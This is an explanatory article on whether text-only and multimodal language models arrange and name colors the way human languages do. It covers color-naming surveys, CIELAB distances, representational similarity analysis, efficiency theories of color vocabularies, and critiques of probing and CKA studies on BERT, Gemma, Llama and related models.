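# Do language models divide color the way human languages do?

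## What is compared when a model's colors are set against ours?

People can tell a great many colors apart, but in ordinary talk they use only a few words for them. English has eleven basic color terms (short, common, general words for colors): black, white, gray, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, orange, purple and pink. Other languages have fewer or more, and the boundaries between the words fall in different places. Greek has one basic term for light blue (*galazio*) and another for dark blue (*ble*), and the Himba of Namibia use a single word, *serandu*, for both red and pink. *Colour in Translation* (Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples.

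A text-only language model learns about color only from how people write about it. A multimodal model also learns from images, usually through a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Researchers have asked whether either kind of model arranges colors much as people do. The answer depends heavily on what they compare and how they present the colors to the model.

### Color chips and the people who named them

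Three properties describe the color of a surface. Hue is the position on the color wheel, which runs from red through yellow, green and blue and back to red. Lightness runs from black to white. Saturation is the distance from a gray of the same lightness, so a ripe tomato is much more saturated than a faded brick. Albert Munsell built a color system on these properties in the first decade of the twentieth century, and researchers still use standard samples from it, called color chips.

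The largest body of naming data on such chips is the World Color Survey, which began in 1976. Its grid has 320 chips, in 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten more for white, black and the grays between. Kay and Cook describe the procedure in *World Color Survey*. Fieldworkers, most of them linguist-missionaries, showed a speaker the 330 chips one at a time in a fixed, shuffled order and wrote down a name for each. From these answers they picked out the basic color terms, then laid out the whole palette and asked the speaker for the best example of each term. They did this in 110 unwritten languages, with 24 speakers per language on average. The survey was a reply to critics of an earlier study by Brent Berlin and Paul Kay. That study had covered only 20 languages, sometimes with one speaker each, and all the speakers also spoke English.

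We can use such data to work out a language's naming system, which assigns a word to each chip. A naming boundary is a place on the grid where the usual word changes.

Kay and Regier (2003) note that each chip in the grid has the highest saturation available for its hue and lightness. The 330 chips therefore cover only the outer surface of the range of colors and leave out the duller colors inside it. *Delving Deeper Into Color Space*, a naming study that went beyond that surface, notes that researchers knew how far a color could vary in hue or lightness and keep its basic name, but had no such information for saturation.

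A second drawback of the survey for work on language models is that its languages were unwritten, so they contribute little or nothing to a model's training text. Studies of models therefore use data from widely written languages, and for English they often use *The color lexicon of American English* (Lindsey and Brown, 2014). In that study, 51 American speakers named the same 330 chips with any single word they liked, and gave 122 different words. A cluster analysis reduced these to 20 categories: the eleven basic ones and nine more, among them peach, teal, lavender and maroon. In a second round, the speakers could use only basic terms. Most of the extra words from the first round were for chips on the boundaries between basic categories, which people named inconsistently. Some speakers put teal between green and blue, and more women than men did so.

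So the English boundary between green and blue is a summary of people who disagree, and a fair test of a model has to allow for that. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had 103 English speakers name the chips online from a list of 15 words. They compared the result with Lindsey and Brown's free naming using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings of the chips are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance. The two groups of speakers scored 0.75, which gives an idea of how much disagreement to allow for. The tasks differed somewhat, which may have lowered the score, but it would be odd to require a model to score much higher.

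### From chips to distances

Names give categories. To say how far apart two colors are, most studies use CIELAB, a color space that the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) introduced in 1976. It gives every color three numbers. L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The number a\* is negative toward green and positive toward red, and b\* is negative toward blue and positive toward yellow. A neutral gray has zero for both. The color difference, written ΔE, is in its simplest form the straight-line distance between two points:

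ΔE = √[(L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]

A medium gray with a trace of pink, at (50, 2.5, 0), and a light purplish pink, at (73, 25, −18), differ by 23 in lightness, 22.5 on the green–red axis and 18 on the blue–yellow axis. The squares of these differences are 529, 506.25 and 324, which add up to 1,359.25. The square root of that sum, 36.9, is the distance between the two colors.

CIELAB is designed so that colors an equal distance apart look equally different, but it achieves this only roughly. David MacAdam showed in 1942 that the smallest difference an observer can notice varies from one region of color to another. Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* that straight-line distance in CIELAB still fails to predict such thresholds consistently. The CIE's current remedy is CIEDE2000, a formula that starts from the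 same three coordinates but weights differences in lightness, saturation and hue according to where the two colors lie, with a special correction for blues.

Switching from straight-line distance to CIEDE2000 can reverse which of two colors is closer to a third. *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula* (Sharma, Wu and Dalal, 2005) lists pairs of colors with their correct CIEDE2000 values so that programmers can check their code. One pair is the gray and the purplish pink, whose difference falls from 36.9 to 27.1. Another is the same gray and a bluish green at (56, −27, −3), whose difference rises from 30.3 to 31.9. The gray is therefore closer to the green by straight-line distance but closer to the pink by CIEDE2000. A researcher who ranks pairs by closeness and scores a model against that ranking would score it differently depending on the formula.

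Neither number is a human judgment. ISO/CIE's *Colorimetry* (2022), the official standard for CIEDE2000, specifies the formula for differences of 0 to 5 CIELAB units between two samples that touch, on a gray background in simulated daylight. A CIE (2019) report that checks the formulas against visual data also covers only small differences between adjacent colors. Sharma and colleagues state that the formula applies to small differences, and they included a few pairs with large differences only because large numbers expose programming errors. Studies of models, however, routinely compare red with green or yellow with blue, which are many tens of units apart.

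Wang, Cui and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of colour‐difference formulae for different colour‐difference magnitudes*, point out that most formulas fit data from a limited range of differences, and they tested six formulas and color spaces on a wider one. CIEDE2000 did reasonably well on the large differences, which averaged 50 units and which people compared by judging the ratios between them. Across the whole experiment, plain CIELAB was the only one of the six that did not predict people's judgments with great accuracy. CIEDE2000 is therefore a serviceable substitute for human ratings when nobody has collected them, and plain CIELAB is a rougher one. But matching CIELAB doesn't show that a model matches people, and a model that departs from CIELAB could even be closer to human judgment. Ratings from people are the better standard where they exist.

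### Distances, boundaries and what is inside

Color geometry is the whole pattern of distances among colors. This pattern and the naming boundaries do not determine each other. A Greek and an English speaker may agree exactly on how similar two blues are but disagree on whether one word covers both. Two chips that everyone calls green can also be farther apart than a green chip and its blue neighbor. Similarity judgments and naming can diverge in models too. When Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4, an older multimodal model from OpenAI, colors as CIELAB coordinates instead of the web codes they had used at first, its similarity ratings still predicted human ones, but its color naming got worse.

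The geometry of a model's colors can be compared with ours at a fine or a coarse scale. Ehab and colleagues test the fine scale. Around each of 18 reference colors, they check whether the shades a vision encoder treats as close are the ones people can hardly tell from the reference. A network could fail that test and still match people at the coarse scale, with orange between red and yellow and blue far away.

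Both distances and boundaries can come from a model's answers, and a match there is behavioral agreement. Researchers can also compare the internal representation, the numbers a network computes between input and output. A text model first cuts its input into words or pieces of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and each layer computes a new list from the ones before it. These intermediate lists are called hidden states, and the model uses the last of them to predict a word. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for one item, and researchers can take it from any layer. For instance, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) ran color words through a model, alone or inside sentences such as "the skirt is red", and took an embedding for each word at every layer (*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure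 Without Grounding?*). The procedure is simpler with a vision encoder, which takes in a plain patch of color and outputs, say, 512 numbers. In either case, researchers can measure how close the embeddings of two colors are without asking the model anything.

Experimenters can give a model a color as a word, a numerical code or an image patch. The usual code is the hex code used in web design, such as #FF8000. Each pair of characters is a number in base 16, and the three pairs give the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. In #FF8000, red is 255, green is 128 and blue is 0, which makes orange. Hex codes let experimenters present any color to a model that takes only text. However, the conversion from hex code to CIELAB is public, so a model could in principle calculate the distance between two codes without having any arrangement of colors of its own.

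Marjieh and colleagues checked for this by giving GPT-4 the same colors in all three forms. The correlation between its similarity ratings and people's was 0.84 with hex codes, 0.79 when they replaced each code by the nearest standard color word, and 0.77 with images. Arithmetic on the codes therefore cannot be the main explanation, though it may add a little. The similar figures do not make the three tests interchangeable, because a model can succeed at each of them for a different reason:

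| Color given as | Distances | Naming boundaries | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | What writers' use of the words reveals about similarity | Only the reverse task: which chip or code fits the word | Whether embeddings of color words lie in the same arrangement as the colors |
| Hex code | Knowledge of the notation, perhaps with arithmetic | Links between codes and names, which web pages often print side by side | Whether the network turns the digits into a position among colors |
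| Image patch | What the vision encoder keeps of the color | The nearest thing to a speaker naming a chip | Whether training on images arranges colors, with or without words |

Not every cell applies to every model, because a text-only model cannot take a color patch as input, and a vision encoder on its own cannot take or produce words.

### Comparing two sets of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the distances between colors in a model's embedding space with the distances between the same colors in human color space. The coordinates can't be compared directly because CIELAB has three numbers per color and an embedding has hundreds, none of which need correspond to lightness or redness.

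Suppose people rate how different four colors look, from 0 to 10, and a researcher measures the distances among a model's embeddings of the same four. Each set of distances is a four-by-four table, but the distance from red to blue is also the distance from blue to red, and every color is at distance zero from itself. That leaves six numbers for each side. The ones here are invented:

| Pair | People's rating | Rank | Distance in the model | Rank |
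|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| orange–yellow | 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 |
| red–yellow | 5 | 3 | 0.30 | 4 |
| red–blue | 8 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| orange–blue | 9 | 5 | 0.50 | 6 |
| yellow–blue | 10 | 6 | 0.45 | 5 |

The difference in units does not matter because the next step uses only the order of the values. To compute Kendall's τ, the rank correlation that Abdou and colleagues use, we take the rows two at a time and check whether both columns put them in the same order. Six rows give 15 pairs, and the columns disagree on two. People find red closer to yellow than to blue, while the model has red closer to blue, as might happen if its training text often mentions red and blue together, for example when describing flags. People also put orange slightly closer to blue than yellow is, while the model puts yellow closer. That leaves 13 agreements and 2 disagreements, so τ =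 (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. Identical orderings would give 1, exactly opposite ones −1, and unrelated ones something near 0.

The correlation of 0.73 could be due to chance. The six distances are not independent, since moving blue changes three of them at once. The usual check is to shuffle the color labels on one side and compute the correlation again. Four labels can be arranged in 24 ways, and with these numbers only the correct arrangement reaches 0.73. The probability of getting a correlation this high by chance is therefore 1 in 24, or about 4 percent, which is the lowest this test can give with four colors.

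Real studies use more colors. Abdou and colleagues compare the 18 words that Lindsey and Brown's speakers used most. They place each word in CIELAB at the average position of the chips people gave that name. Eighteen words make 153 pairs, and the full grid of 330 chips would make 54,285. With that many pairs, a correlation far below 0.73 can rule out chance even when the two arrangements differ in many places. RSA also doesn't show whether the model uses the arrangement being measured, and several objections to the method are based on this limitation.

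## Why do languages draw color boundaries where they do?

In 1969 Berlin and Kay proposed that every language takes its basic color terms from the same eleven categories, the ones English has words for. They also proposed a partly fixed order in which languages gain these terms. A language with only two terms has one for dark colors and one for light colors. Red comes third, then green and yellow in either order, then blue, then brown, and after that purple, pink, orange and gray. Universalists hold this view, while relativists hold that color categories are largely conventions that could differ between communities.

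### Universals and their critics

The relativists raised serious objections to Berlin and Kay's evidence. Berlin and Kay gathered their data in the San Francisco Bay Area, and 17 of their 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies. They also judged by eye that the categories of different languages clustered in the same places, and people easily see clusters in randomly scattered points.

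Some languages did not seem to fit the pattern either. *Resolving the question of color naming universals* (Kay and Regier, 2003) mentions Hanunóo and Zuni, whose color terms some scholars think partly describe freshness or dryness, and Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea whose color boundaries differ from those of English. People's memory for colors follows the boundaries in their own language. In a common experiment, a person sees one color and shortly afterward has to pick it out from a pair. According to the review in *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, English speakers do better when one color is green and the other blue than when both have the same name. Berinmo speakers do better when the two colors fall on opposite sides of a Berinmo boundary, but English boundaries don't help them.

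Kay and Regier replaced judgment by eye with a statistical test on the World Color Survey. They represented each color term by the average CIELAB position of the chips that speakers gave that name. They then measured the distance from each term to the nearest term in every other language and added up these distances. A small total means that terms from different languages lie close together.

To find out how large the total would be by chance, Kay and Regier rotated each language's points together around the hue circle by a random angle. This preserved the spacing between a language's terms but removed their alignment with other languages. They did this 1,000 times, and the real total was smaller than every random one. A similar test showed that the survey's terms lie closer to those of Berlin and Kay's languages than expected by chance, so the pattern is not limited to industrialized societies.

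English terms fit the pattern too. On average, 153 of the survey speakers' term centers fell on each chip at the center of an English basic term, compared with 61 on each of the other chips. But this result covers only centers. Kay and Regier accept that boundaries vary significantly, and most of the survey's languages have one word for green and blue together. A model could therefore match the universal centers and still miss a particular language's boundaries.

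### Boundaries and the shape of color space

In *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space* (2007), Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal proposed that the pattern comes from the uneven shape of color space. Arranged by similarity, the colors people can see form a lumpy ball. The most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark, so the surface bulges in some places and not in others. In their account, a good naming system puts similar colors under one word and dissimilar colors under different words, and the uneven shape makes some divisions better at this than others.

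Their score for a naming system is a sum over all pairs of chips. Each pair has a similarity, which is 1 for identical colors and falls toward 0 as the CIELAB distance grows. A pair with the same name adds its similarity to the score, and a pair with different names adds 1 minus its similarity. For example, two chips with a similarity of 0.9 add 0.9 if they share a name and 0.1 if they do not.

In the rotation test, the researchers shifted all of a language's color boundaries by the same number of columns along the hue axis of the chip grid and computed this score again. The shifted system has the same number of words and the same category shapes on the grid, but its categories cover different colors. If color space were even around the hue circle, the shift would not change the score. On average across the survey's languages, the score was highest with the boundaries in their real place.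 Anyone who has a language model's names for the chips can run the same test on them.

The explanation works best for small vocabularies. Regier and colleagues compared languages with optimal systems of up to six categories. In *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, Jraissati and Douven (2017) applied the same criterion to larger systems. The results were mixed for seven to ten categories and unsatisfactory for eleven. They suggest that other criteria begin to matter as naming systems get more complex. This is a difficulty for work on language models, because most of it uses English, which has eleven basic color terms.

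### What a word costs and what it conveys

The 2007 score can compare ways of dividing colors among a given number of words, but it does not determine how many words to have. More words let people be more precise, but they are harder to learn and choose among. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) argue that languages strike a near-optimal balance between precision and simplicity. Their theory applies the Information Bottleneck (IB), a general method for compressing data while keeping the information that matters.

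The theory describes a speaker who wants to tell a listener about a color. The speaker's idea of the color is a little blurred, so the theory represents the meaning M as a spread of probabilities over the colors near the one the speaker saw. The speaker says a word, W, and from it the listener tries to infer the color, U. Two quantities describe how a naming system performs, both in bits:

- Complexity, I(M;W), is how much the word reveals about the meaning the speaker has in mind.
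- Accuracy, I(W;U), is how much the word tells the listener about the color.

Both are cases of mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For complexity the formula is

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [q(w|m) / q(w)]

where the sum runs over all meanings and words. Here p(m) is how often speakers need to express the meaning m, q(w|m) is the probability that they use the word w for it, and q(w) is how often they use w overall. An efficient naming system is one that minimizes

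I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

The number β sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth relative to a bit of complexity.

Take four equally likely colors: scarlet, crimson, navy and royal blue. If each color always gets the same word and the words are equally common, complexity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of words. One word for everything costs 0 bits, two words cost 1 bit and four words cost 2 bits. Suppose also that the speaker's idea of a color is blurred, with a probability of 3/4 on the right color and 1/4 on its neighbor, so that scarlet blurs into crimson and navy into royal blue. The accuracies are then as follows:

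| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all four | 0 | 0 |
| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 |
| One word for scarlet and navy, one for crimson and royal blue | 1 | 0.19 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.19 |

The two systems with two words require the same number of bits, but the one that groups neighbors conveys five times as much information. Going from two words to four requires another bit but adds only 0.19 bits of accuracy, because the speaker cannot reliably tell the neighbors apart. Of these four systems, the single word is best when β is below 1, separate words for reds and blues are best from 1 to about 5.3, and four words are best above that.

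For real colors, Zaslavsky and colleagues computed the highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. No naming system can exceed the resulting curve, and the languages of the World Color Survey and American English lie close to it. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), an early version of the work, reports an average shortfall from optimal of 0.18, with each language measured at the β where it comes closest. The shortfall was 0.70 under a rival theory that measures complexity by the number of common color terms. The paper also compares each language's categories with those of the optimal system for its β. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average difference was 0.18, compared with 0.47 under the rival theory.

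So a single number, β, accounts for much of the variation among languages. As β rises from 1, the optimal systems gain categories one after another. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) notes that the sequence roughly follows the order Berlin and Kay had proposed. The theory also explains why people name colors inconsistently near the boundaries, since the choice between two words can be partly random in an efficient system.

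Besides the theory itself, the curve depends on CIELAB, which has known flaws, and on p(m), which Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated from the naming data and averaged over languages. To guard against circularity, they left out a fifth of the languages at a time, estimated p(m) from the rest and scored the ones they had left out. The scores above come from this check.

Color vocabularies can also become efficient without anyone aiming for efficiency. In *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns*, Baronchelli and colleagues (2010) simulated speakers who had human limits on telling hues apart and settled on names through repeated language games. In an analysis like Kay and Regier's, the resulting vocabularies clustered much as those in the survey do.

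### Warm and cool colors

People do not need to talk about all colors equally often, and Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, argue that this shapes their vocabulary. They imagine a speaker who names one chip and a listener who has to find it. The listener's average surprisal for a chip c measures how much uncertainty the name leaves:

S(c) = Σ P(w|c) log₂ [1 / P(c|w)]

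The sum is over the words speakers use for the chip. If they always use the same word, the surprisal is 4 bits when that word covers 16 chips equally and 2 bits when it covers only four.

The team collected names for 80 color chips from English speakers, Spanish speakers in Bolivia and the Tsimane', an Amazonian people who farm, hunt and forage. After hearing a color's name, a listener would have an average of 3.80 bits of uncertainty about which chip was meant in English and 4.88 bits in Tsimane', equivalent to guessing among about 14 and 29 equally likely chips, respectively. Still, speakers of all three languages communicated warm colors (reds, oranges, yellows and browns) more precisely than blues and greens. The same was true in all 110 languages of the World Color Survey.

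Gibson and colleagues' explanation is that the things people talk about tend to be warm-colored. Observers had marked the main object in each of 20,000 photographs, and these objects were more often red, orange or yellow, while the backgrounds were more often blue or green. The more often a color belonged to an object, the lower its surprisal, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.57 in the three languages. The researchers concede that cause and effect could run the other way. Fruit, for example, may have evolved warm colors because primates notice them.

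Zaslavsky and coauthors dispute part of this in a reply, *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018). They argue that the shape of perceptual color space could by itself produce the advantage of warm colors, although they find signs of communicative need that this shape cannot explain. A model trained on human text or photographs would pick up some of this bias toward objects, so a warm–cool difference in its naming would be weak evidence that it sees color as we do.

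### Do categories come before words?

If color categories were already present in vision, infants should have them before they can speak. Skelton and colleagues tested this with babies of four to six months, who tend to look longer at things that seem new. *Infants look longer at colours that adults like* reports that the researchers let the babies get used to one hue and then showed them another, with a separate group for each of 13 pairs. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports that the results pointed to categories for red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

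Brain measurements also support this. Kuriki, Yang and colleagues, in *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*, used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brains of infants aged five to seven months. Blood oxygen rose when a display alternated between green and blue, but not when it alternated between two greens the same CIELAB distance apart. But CIELAB distance only approximates how different two colors look, so the change from green to blue may have looked bigger to the infants.

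Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, add that infants of this age have already had months of exposure to their culture. The researchers instead tested macaques, whose color vision is almost identical to ours. A monkey saw a color, waited less than a second and then chose the match from four options by looking at it. If monkeys have color categories, their mistakes should lean toward the center of each category. English-speaking adults' mistakes on similar tasks lean toward four centers, in the pinks, oranges, greens and blues.

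Over 209,456 trials, the four macaques' mistakes seemed to lean toward two colors, a peach and a teal. Simulations showed that the same lean would appear without color categories if the 64 test colors were unevenly spaced to a monkey's eye. Near the center of a category, a monkey should mistake the color farther from the center for its nearer neighbor more often than the reverse, while uneven spacing alone should make both mistakes equally common. The monkeys' pooled data fitted uneven spacing better.

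Garside and colleagues conclude that macaques don't share color categories. One monkey had its own category, so the ability to form categories may be innate, while agreeing on particular ones may require language or something like it. The results may not apply to human infants, and the test colors had equal lightness and saturation, so they included no good examples of red or yellow. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that primate vision alone produces the categories people share.

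Evidence also suggests that color words affect how people distinguish colors they are looking at. Russian has no single basic word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (2007), Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues showed 26 Russian and 24 English speakers three blue squares and asked which of the bottom two matched the top one. The Russian speakers answered faster when the bottom two had different Russian names than when they shared one, but the English speakers did not.

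The advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers kept a string of digits in mind, but not when they did a spatial task. A skeptic quoted in BioEd Online's *Seeing blues* asked whether Russians might have a word for light blue because they see it as distinct. That could be how the word arose, but a lasting difference in eyesight should not disappear when people rehearse digits. Rehearsing the digits more likely kept the color words from influencing the decision.

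A neural network can show a related effect. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* trained simulated "Russian" and "English" networks on shades of blue and green. Internal responses to the blues differed more in the "Russian" network, which had two words for them, than in the "English" one (11.9 against 7.9 on the study's measure). Responses to the greens differed about equally in both.

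### Where a model's boundary could come from

A model might switch from "green" to "blue" at the same chips as English speakers for different reasons. Training on images may have given it a color space with an uneven shape like ours, in which that is a good place for a boundary. Some vision networks form color categories without any words. Boundaries can also arise from the need to communicate with few words, as they did among Baronchelli's artificial speakers. Or the model may have copied the boundary from text in which people had already named the colors.

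English color naming lies near the optimal curve on the information bottleneck (IB) measure, so a model that copies English well will too, whatever its internal representation of color. A good IB score therefore doesn't show whether the model found an efficient system or copied one. Experiments with invented color words are more informative because they leave the model less usage to copy.

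## Do text-trained models store the arrangement of colors?

Abdou and colleagues tested whether three early text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, store the arrangement of colors. All three are small by today's standards, but later studies build on the same measurements.

### Eighteen words in three models

The researchers tested each of their 18 color words alone, in sentences from the web, and in 366 sentences that used three fixed patterns to describe the same objects with every color word. They compared the embeddings with CIELAB using RSA and a linear probe, a simple map fitted to predict colors from embeddings.

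They ran the same tests on two simpler sources of word vectors. One was pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often two words appear near each other than their frequencies would predict. The other was fastText, which learns one fixed vector per word from nearby words. The figures below for the language models come from the best layer.

| Source of the word vectors | RSA (Kendall's τ) | Probe selectivity |
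|---|---|---|
| BERT, word alone | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| BERT, web sentences | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| BERT, fixed sentences | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, word alone | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| ELECTRA, web sentences | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| ELECTRA, fixed sentences | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| PMI, three window sizes | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.72 |

A τ of 0.25 means that if we pick two pairs of color words, the model and CIELAB agree on which pair is closer about five times in eight, compared with four in eight for guessing. The highest value was 0.33, from RoBERTa with the words alone. When the researchers shuffled the colors, none of the correlations remained significant, so the models store some of the arrangement.

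The language models may not store more of the arrangement than fastText does. Using each model's best layer favors the language models, since fastText has only one set of vectors. With the fixed sentences, the average over layers was 0.19 for BERT, 0.16 for ELECTRA and 0.14 for RoBERTa, all below fastText's 0.23. Differences of this size mean little with 18 words, but a good part of the arrangement evidently comes from which words appear near each other.

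Warm colors matched CIELAB better than cool ones. Color words that often appear in set phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched worse, and those that more often modify a noun directly matched better. How often a word appeared in statements like "the banana is yellow" made no significant difference.

### What the linear probe measures

A linear probe predicts each CIELAB coordinate as a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. For lightness, the prediction is

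L\* ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where x₁ to x_d are the numbers in the embedding, and a\* and b\* have weights of their own. Researchers fit the weights on part of the data and check the predictions on the rest. RSA gives every dimension of the embedding a say, whereas a probe can ignore the dimensions that have nothing to do with color.

A probe with a thousand weights per coordinate can also fit data that contain no real pattern. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task in 2019, which trains the same probe on a random version of the problem. Abdou and colleagues shuffled the CIELAB values among the color chips, refitted the probe and averaged the results over ten shuffles. Selectivity is the share of variance the probe explains with the real colors minus the share it explains with the shuffled ones. It was about 0.75, which looks far more impressive than the RSA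 results.

However, much of this score comes from how the researchers built the task. The probe predicts the colors of chips, but chips have no embeddings of their own, so the researchers gave each chip an average of the color words' embeddings, weighted by how many speakers had used each word for it. If 60 percent called a chip green and 40 percent called it blue, its embedding is 0.6 times that of "green" plus 0.4 times that of "blue". The input therefore already contains human naming data, which helps the probe because chips with similar names have similar colors.

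Let p be a chip's naming shares, E the table of 18 word embeddings and W the probe's weights. The chip's embedding is pE, and the prediction is pEW plus a constant. Eighteen lists of a thousand numbers are almost always linearly independent, and when they are, W can be chosen to make EW equal any 18-by-3 table. The best possible fit is then the same whether E comes from BERT or from a random number generator. The model can affect the fit only because the probe penalizes large weights.

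Shuffling the chips' colors does not expose the problem, because it also breaks the link between names and colors. A better control would give each word a random vector and leave the colors in place.

The results for four smaller versions of BERT fit this account. From the smallest to the largest, the best RSA correlation doubled from 0.08 to 0.16, but probe selectivity rose only from 0.73 to 0.74. The RSA results are therefore better evidence about the models than probe selectivity, and they show a weak match.

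### Color names that people make up

Common color words are also an easy case. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro, 2023) used 953,522 names that visitors to a website had invented for particular colors, such as "funeral roses" and "mathematically perfect purple". Each name has its own embedding and color, so the probe doesn't use averaged naming data.

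The researchers scored each color name for subjectivity and concreteness and tested BERT, RoBERTa, T5 (another text-only model) and fastText. The match between embeddings and colors was low, and it was lower for more subjective names. FastText again did well for a simple method.

The probe worked better within a family of names that share a word than across families. Among the yellows, it scored 0.81 on names about the sun, 0.74 on names about bananas and 0.53 on names about taxis, but only 0.45 on the three families together. Within a family, the probe only has to learn how the other words shift the color, while across families it needs a common scale.

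In a second experiment, the models had to fill in the missing word in sentences of the form "this color is … than that one", after seeing some completed examples. The 81 possible answers included "darker", "lighter" and "deeper". The score was 1 if the model ranked the right answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The average was 0.68 on the three groups of yellows together, and scores across the whole collection hardly depended on subjectivity.

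Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models have learned how the descriptions relate to one another but cannot translate this into color coordinates. A simpler possibility is that a few comparatives are much more common than the rest. A model could then score well by always ranking those first, and its score would not depend on subjectivity either.

### Newer models, layer by layer

In October 2026, the same researchers tested newer models in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026). They used five text-only models (two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5) and one multimodal model, PaliGemma 2. They ran color descriptions through each model and, at each layer, averaged the hidden states of all the tokens (words or pieces of words). One dataset has 8,521 plain descriptions, such as "dark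 green", in ten languages, and another has 21,364 invented names in six languages. They also used 122 Munsell chips.

Their main measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of similarities over the same items. The first step turns distances into similarities:

K(i,j) = exp[−D(i,j)² / 2σ²]

Here D(i,j) is the distance between items i and j, and σ is the median distance. The second step centers each table by subtracting the average of the row and the average of the column from every entry and adding back the overall average. If A is the centered table for the model and B the one for CIELAB, then

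CKA = Σ A(i,j) B(i,j) / √[Σ A(i,j)² × Σ B(i,j)²]

Identical tables score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0 in large samples.

Small samples can score high by accident. Suppose that in CIELAB the similarity of red and orange is 0.8 and blue has a similarity of 0.2 to both. A model wrongly pairs red with blue instead, at 0.8, and gives orange 0.2 with both. After centering, and after multiplying by 15 to remove fractions, the two tables are:

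| | CIELAB: red | orange | blue | Model: red | orange | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 4 | 1 | −5 | 4 | −5 | 1 |
| orange | 1 | 4 | −5 | −5 | 10 | −5 |
| blue | −5 | −5 | 10 | 1 | −5 | 4 |

The products of matching cells add up to 126, and the squares in each table add up to 234. CKA is therefore 126/234, or 0.54, even though the model has paired the wrong colors. Most of the 126 comes from the diagonal, where each color is compared with itself. The diagonal matters less as the number of items grows, so CKA values from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

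Loyola and colleagues knew of this problem. The Munsell chips had scored higher than the descriptions, so they drew five random samples of 122 English descriptions to match the number of chips. Most of the gap disappeared. These are the averages for the samples:

| Model | Highest CKA with CIELAB | Layer of the highest value | CKA at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 |
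| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.25 | 4.4 (average) | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |

With samples of up to 1,000 descriptions, the last layer scored only 0.02 to 0.10. The researchers conclude that early and intermediate layers hold some perceptual structure and that later layers discard it because they serve to predict the next word.

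They also used CKA to compare languages with one another, matching descriptions of the same colors. Average agreement between languages ranged across models from 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and from 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. Agreement was highest in Llama at both layers, though it fell from 0.71 to 0.56. Since languages agree with one another more than any of them agrees with CIELAB, the researchers argue that the models learn a geometry of color language that is partly universal but does not reflect perception.

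The comparison is less clear than it looks because six of the ten languages in the plain dataset have fewer than 300 descriptions each, and small samples raise CKA. The languages also share vocabulary. For example, one Portuguese description is "navy".

### How much do shared words explain?

Layer 0 is the model's input table, which holds one fixed vector for each token. The model has not yet combined any words at that point, so the vector for "dark green" is simply the average of the vectors for "dark" and "green". In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the input table matches CIELAB better than any later layer does, so it is misleading to say that these models have a perceptual stage in the early to intermediate layers.

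An input table can partly match CIELAB without storing any arrangement of colors, even if its vectors for "green", "blue" and "red" are all equally far apart. "Dark green" and "light green" share a word, so their averaged vectors are close, and greens are also close in CIELAB.

The researchers' own comparison supports the same conclusion. They separated the English descriptions that contain a basic color term from those that do not, such as "dull teal". In the four models tested on all 4,677 descriptions, the highest CKA was 0.31 to 0.40 with a basic term and 0.07 to 0.10 without. They take this to mean that explicit color words evoke perceptual categories. But the descriptions with basic terms repeat the same eleven words, and that repetition alone could explain much of the fourfold difference.

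The random and shuffled baselines scored near zero, but they do not rule out the possibility that the alignment comes from words shared between descriptions. A more informative baseline would give every word its own random vector and average the vectors in each description, so that only shared words could produce alignment. Another option is to compare only descriptions that have no words in common.

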